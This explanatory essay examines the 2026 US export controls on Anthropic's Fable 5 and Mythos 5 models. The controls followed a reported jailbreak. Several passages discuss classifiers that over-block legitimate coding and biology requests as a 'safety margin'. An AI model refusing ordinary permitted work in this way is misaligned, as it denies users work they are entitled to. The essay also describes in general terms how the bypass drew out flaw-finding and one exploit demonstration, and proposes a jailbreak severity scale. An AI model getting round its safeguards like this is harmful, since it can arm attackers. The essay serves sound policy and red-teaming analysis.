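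According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) gives the same dates for the end of the controls and Fable's return. SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls.

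The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests the order was likely based on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used this power on sales of chips to China. If this reading is right, the department was now using the power more broadly than ever before, and applying it to a fear about hacking.

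### What each side said

Officials objected to Anthropic's attitude as well as to the jailbreak. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Officials also expected more of Anthropic because they had told the company, according to several Fox Business sources, that this release would be the first test of the new Order 14409.

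People close to Anthropic dispute much of this. They told reporters that the company had notified the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true. If the company thought the finding was trivial, it might well have sounded dismissive to officials who thought it was an emergency.

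Accounts of the jailbreak differ. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Axios reported that the other companies called officials, but not that they had found anything. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak, and described the result as a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

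Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, to read Amazon's report. She used to work at Microsoft and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she described the result as "the model working as intended" for defenders and said that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic did choose her. A review of the report also can't show what the same jailbreak might have done on harder problems.

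### Three questions that the dispute ran together

A reported jailbreak raises three separate questions: whether someone bypassed a safeguard, what ability the bypass released, and whether that ability exceeded what people could already get. Officials tended to treat the bypass as proof that it had exposed Mythos's abilities, while Anthropic's defenders sometimes argued that harmless results meant no real bypass had occurred.

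Anthropic itself said there was a bypass. Moussouris disagreed because she thought a model should do this kind of work for defenders. They disagreed because Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Anthropic later published the four categories its classifiers use for hacking requests.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
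|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
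| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, managing updates | Allow |

Someone can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything Anthropic considers dangerous. The company placed Amazon's finding within this safety margin, and most of it seems to belong there. But in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described all of this as routine defensive work, although its own categories list exploit development as high-risk. The finding was more than a false alarm, but the exploit code may not have mattered much, because a demonstration can prove that a flaw is real and still be far from a usable attack.

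The only known results bearing on what ability the jailbreak released are the flaws and the one demonstration. Mythos-class models are unusual because they can find several flaws and combine them into a whole attack. Evaluators could check whether the jailbreak gave access to that ability by testing the jailbroken Fable on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker public models can't. ExploitBench would be a reasonable choice, since the earlier Mythos Preview did far better on it than any public model tested at the time. If the jailbroken Fable scored like the public models, the claim about full hacking abilities would be wrong. Neither side's public account includes such a test.

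Anthropic's best evidence comes from testing whether models that were already available could match the results. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to a June report by Jeremy Kahn in Fortune.

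This comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the researchers tried the jailbreak only on easy flaws, weaker models would match the results even if the jailbreak also worked on hard ones. The evidence strongly suggests that the reported output was not dangerous, but it leaves some doubt about whether the jailbreak would work on harder flaws.

### When does a bypass justify withdrawal?

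The government's concern had a reasonable basis. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without these safeguards. If people could easily get past them, Fable would carry much the same risk. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos, so a weak safeguard on one of them would matter less.

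Anthropic argued that if every model with a narrow jailbreak had to be withdrawn, leading developers could release almost no new models. That may overstate the government's position, which applied only to models at Mythos's level or above. But the argument is strong for those models. Anthropic had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry was open to narrow jailbreaks. If so, finding one is little evidence of whether a model's safeguards are strong or weak.

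A universal jailbreak would be much better evidence. Anthropic reported that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total looking for ways past Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, later compared four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. The comparison took place in July, after Anthropic had changed Fable's safeguards, so it doesn't show how the June version would have done.

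Officials had to decide before anyone knew how much the jailbreak unlocked, which makes a short pause easier to defend than a long one. Suppose they thought there was a 5% chance that it opened Mythos's full abilities, and two days of tests then reduced that to 0.1%. Each further day of withdrawal would prevent a fiftieth as much expected harm, while disrupting users about as much as before. Two days might have been a sensible precaution, but the controls lasted 18 days, and it is hard to see what danger justified the later days unless the government had evidence it hasn't disclosed.

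The withdrawal of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. Its users were vetted organisations that already had the abilities officials feared Fable would release, so the jailbreak gave them nothing new. Withdrawing it mainly deprived defenders of a tool. A narrower order could have restricted Fable alone, or limited its work on security, while CAISI tested the jailbreak.

Some people suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. This doesn't show that the fear of the jailbreak was insincere, but the government published neither its order nor a standard, so outsiders couldn't check whether it would have treated another company the same way. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos,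 Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence. Such a process could require officials to tell the developer what the jailbreak does and to set a date for reviewing the decision. Officials would still need a way to act before the evidence was complete, because a truly universal jailbreak could spread within hours.

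### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help, and reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop gives 99.9%, a figure that doesn't appear in Anthropic's post.) When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, the few answers that get through may not have enough detail to help an attacker. The percentage applies only to Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

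Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the review took place before the controls ended. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, which had prompted the withdrawal. But the only public source for this verdict is Anthropic, the company it favours. The Center for AI Safety cites reports from June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, although CAISI published assessments of Chinese models later in the year.

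Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making Fable less useful to defenders. Anthropic seems to have blocked the technique, which she thought it couldn't do, but she seems to have been right that a fix would make Fable less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

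Fable was already blocking a lot of legitimate work. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable's return, users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and blocked questions about basic biology. The classifier targeted hacking, so it may not have caused the biology complaints.

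On the available evidence, the remedy doesn't seem to have been worth the loss of some of Fable's help to programmers, since it prevented Fable from doing something that much weaker models would still do for anyone who asked. The remedy would be easier to justify if the technique could also have produced more dangerous results, which is another reason to test a jailbreak's limits before deciding how to respond.

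### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because governments and developers had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale at the start of July, when Fable returned. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

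A jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures, and the total determines its level.

| Measure | What it asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other public models or tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work for? | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
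| Ease of weaponisation | How much work is it to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted tester is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which graders can raise. They might do so if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if it would take a long time to block, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak.

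Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that lets a model identify software flaws only top specialists could otherwise find. It works on many programs but doesn't help with any other part of an attack. A skilled user needs dozens of tries to make it work, and the tester has told only the developer. The capability gain is high, the breadth is moderate, and the other two scores are low, so medium (CJS-2) seems a reasonable grade. If someone then published a version that worked on the first try, both low scores would rise to the maximum and the grade would probably become high or critical. If free public models could find the same flaws a year later, the grade would drop to CJS-0.

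Anthropic illustrates the last point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. This rating makes sense for one old flaw but less so for a general ability. If every public model learned to write dangerous exploits, a jailbreak that unlocked the same ability in one more model would also be rated CJS-0, even though the total danger had grown. Marginal risk has the same weakness when developers measure it against the latest models.

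By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding gave no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. By the account in Fox Business, it would score near the top for capability gain and breadth, and could well be rated critical. The scale doesn't settle which account is right, but it shows that measuring capability gain would. The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the argument by making capability gain decisive, and Anthropic first outlined it in the post that announced the end of the controls. Giving capability gain that weight is still sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm.

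Discoverability is a weaker measure because a tester can keep a technique secret but can't stop someone else from finding it independently. Amazon's report reached officials within two days of Fable's launch, which suggests that some techniques can be found quickly. A low discoverability score based on secrecy should therefore be temporary.

The scale also does not specify how anyone should respond to a given grade. For the most serious jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. A government would still have to decide at what level it would withdraw a model and who does the grading.

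### Has anyone adopted it?

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, but none of them has announced that it grades jailbreaks this way. In November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. The Forum's system also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use, so Anthropic's main ideas have spread beyond the company, though so far only as a proposal.

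No government has publicly adopted either system. The US testing framework remains secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a way to grade jailbreaks.

In the meantime, each developer decides how serious a report is. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of findings, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. A shared scale would help testers most if someone other than the developer could grade reports, or at least hear appeals.

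### Would a biological case be harder to judge?

SecureBio expects governments to face a similar decision about biology, and thinks they would find it harder. Because a biological attack also requires physical work, there is unlikely to be one clear point at which a model becomes dangerous. SecureBio expects models to become gradually more helpful to people, and fears that officials would have to improvise again with less understanding of the risk.

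Some of the Fable questions would be no harder to answer for a biology jailbreak. Evaluators could still tell whether a model had answered something it was meant to refuse, and could put the same question to other models. Judging how much the answer would help someone misuse biology would be harder. A program can check an exploit in minutes, but specialists would have to judge a laboratory protocol, and they might disagree. Even an accurate protocol might not help a novice, and a laboratory trial would take far too long to guide the decision. A jailbreak scale for biology would therefore have to rely on expert opinion for capability gain, the score that matters most.

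SecureBio is less persuasive about the danger of improvising, because the physical work that makes a biological jailbreak hard to assess also slows an attacker down. Officials would usually have days or weeks to consult specialists, as the simulation in the example safety case suggested, whereas a hacker could use an exploit the same afternoon. But a developer that blocks a jailbreak can't take back the answers people have already received, and no software update can protect people from a pathogen. Briefly suspending a model's biology answers would therefore be easier to justify on weak evidence than withdrawing Fable was, particularly if the model's other uses could continue.

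SecureBio wants the government to prepare by giving independent evaluators access to models, standardising biological tests and keeping advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. It also proposes legal protection for developers that submit to testing and deal with the risks it reveals. Officials could then compare what a jailbreak produced with test results from before it. SecureBio leaves them to decide how much help from a model is too much.
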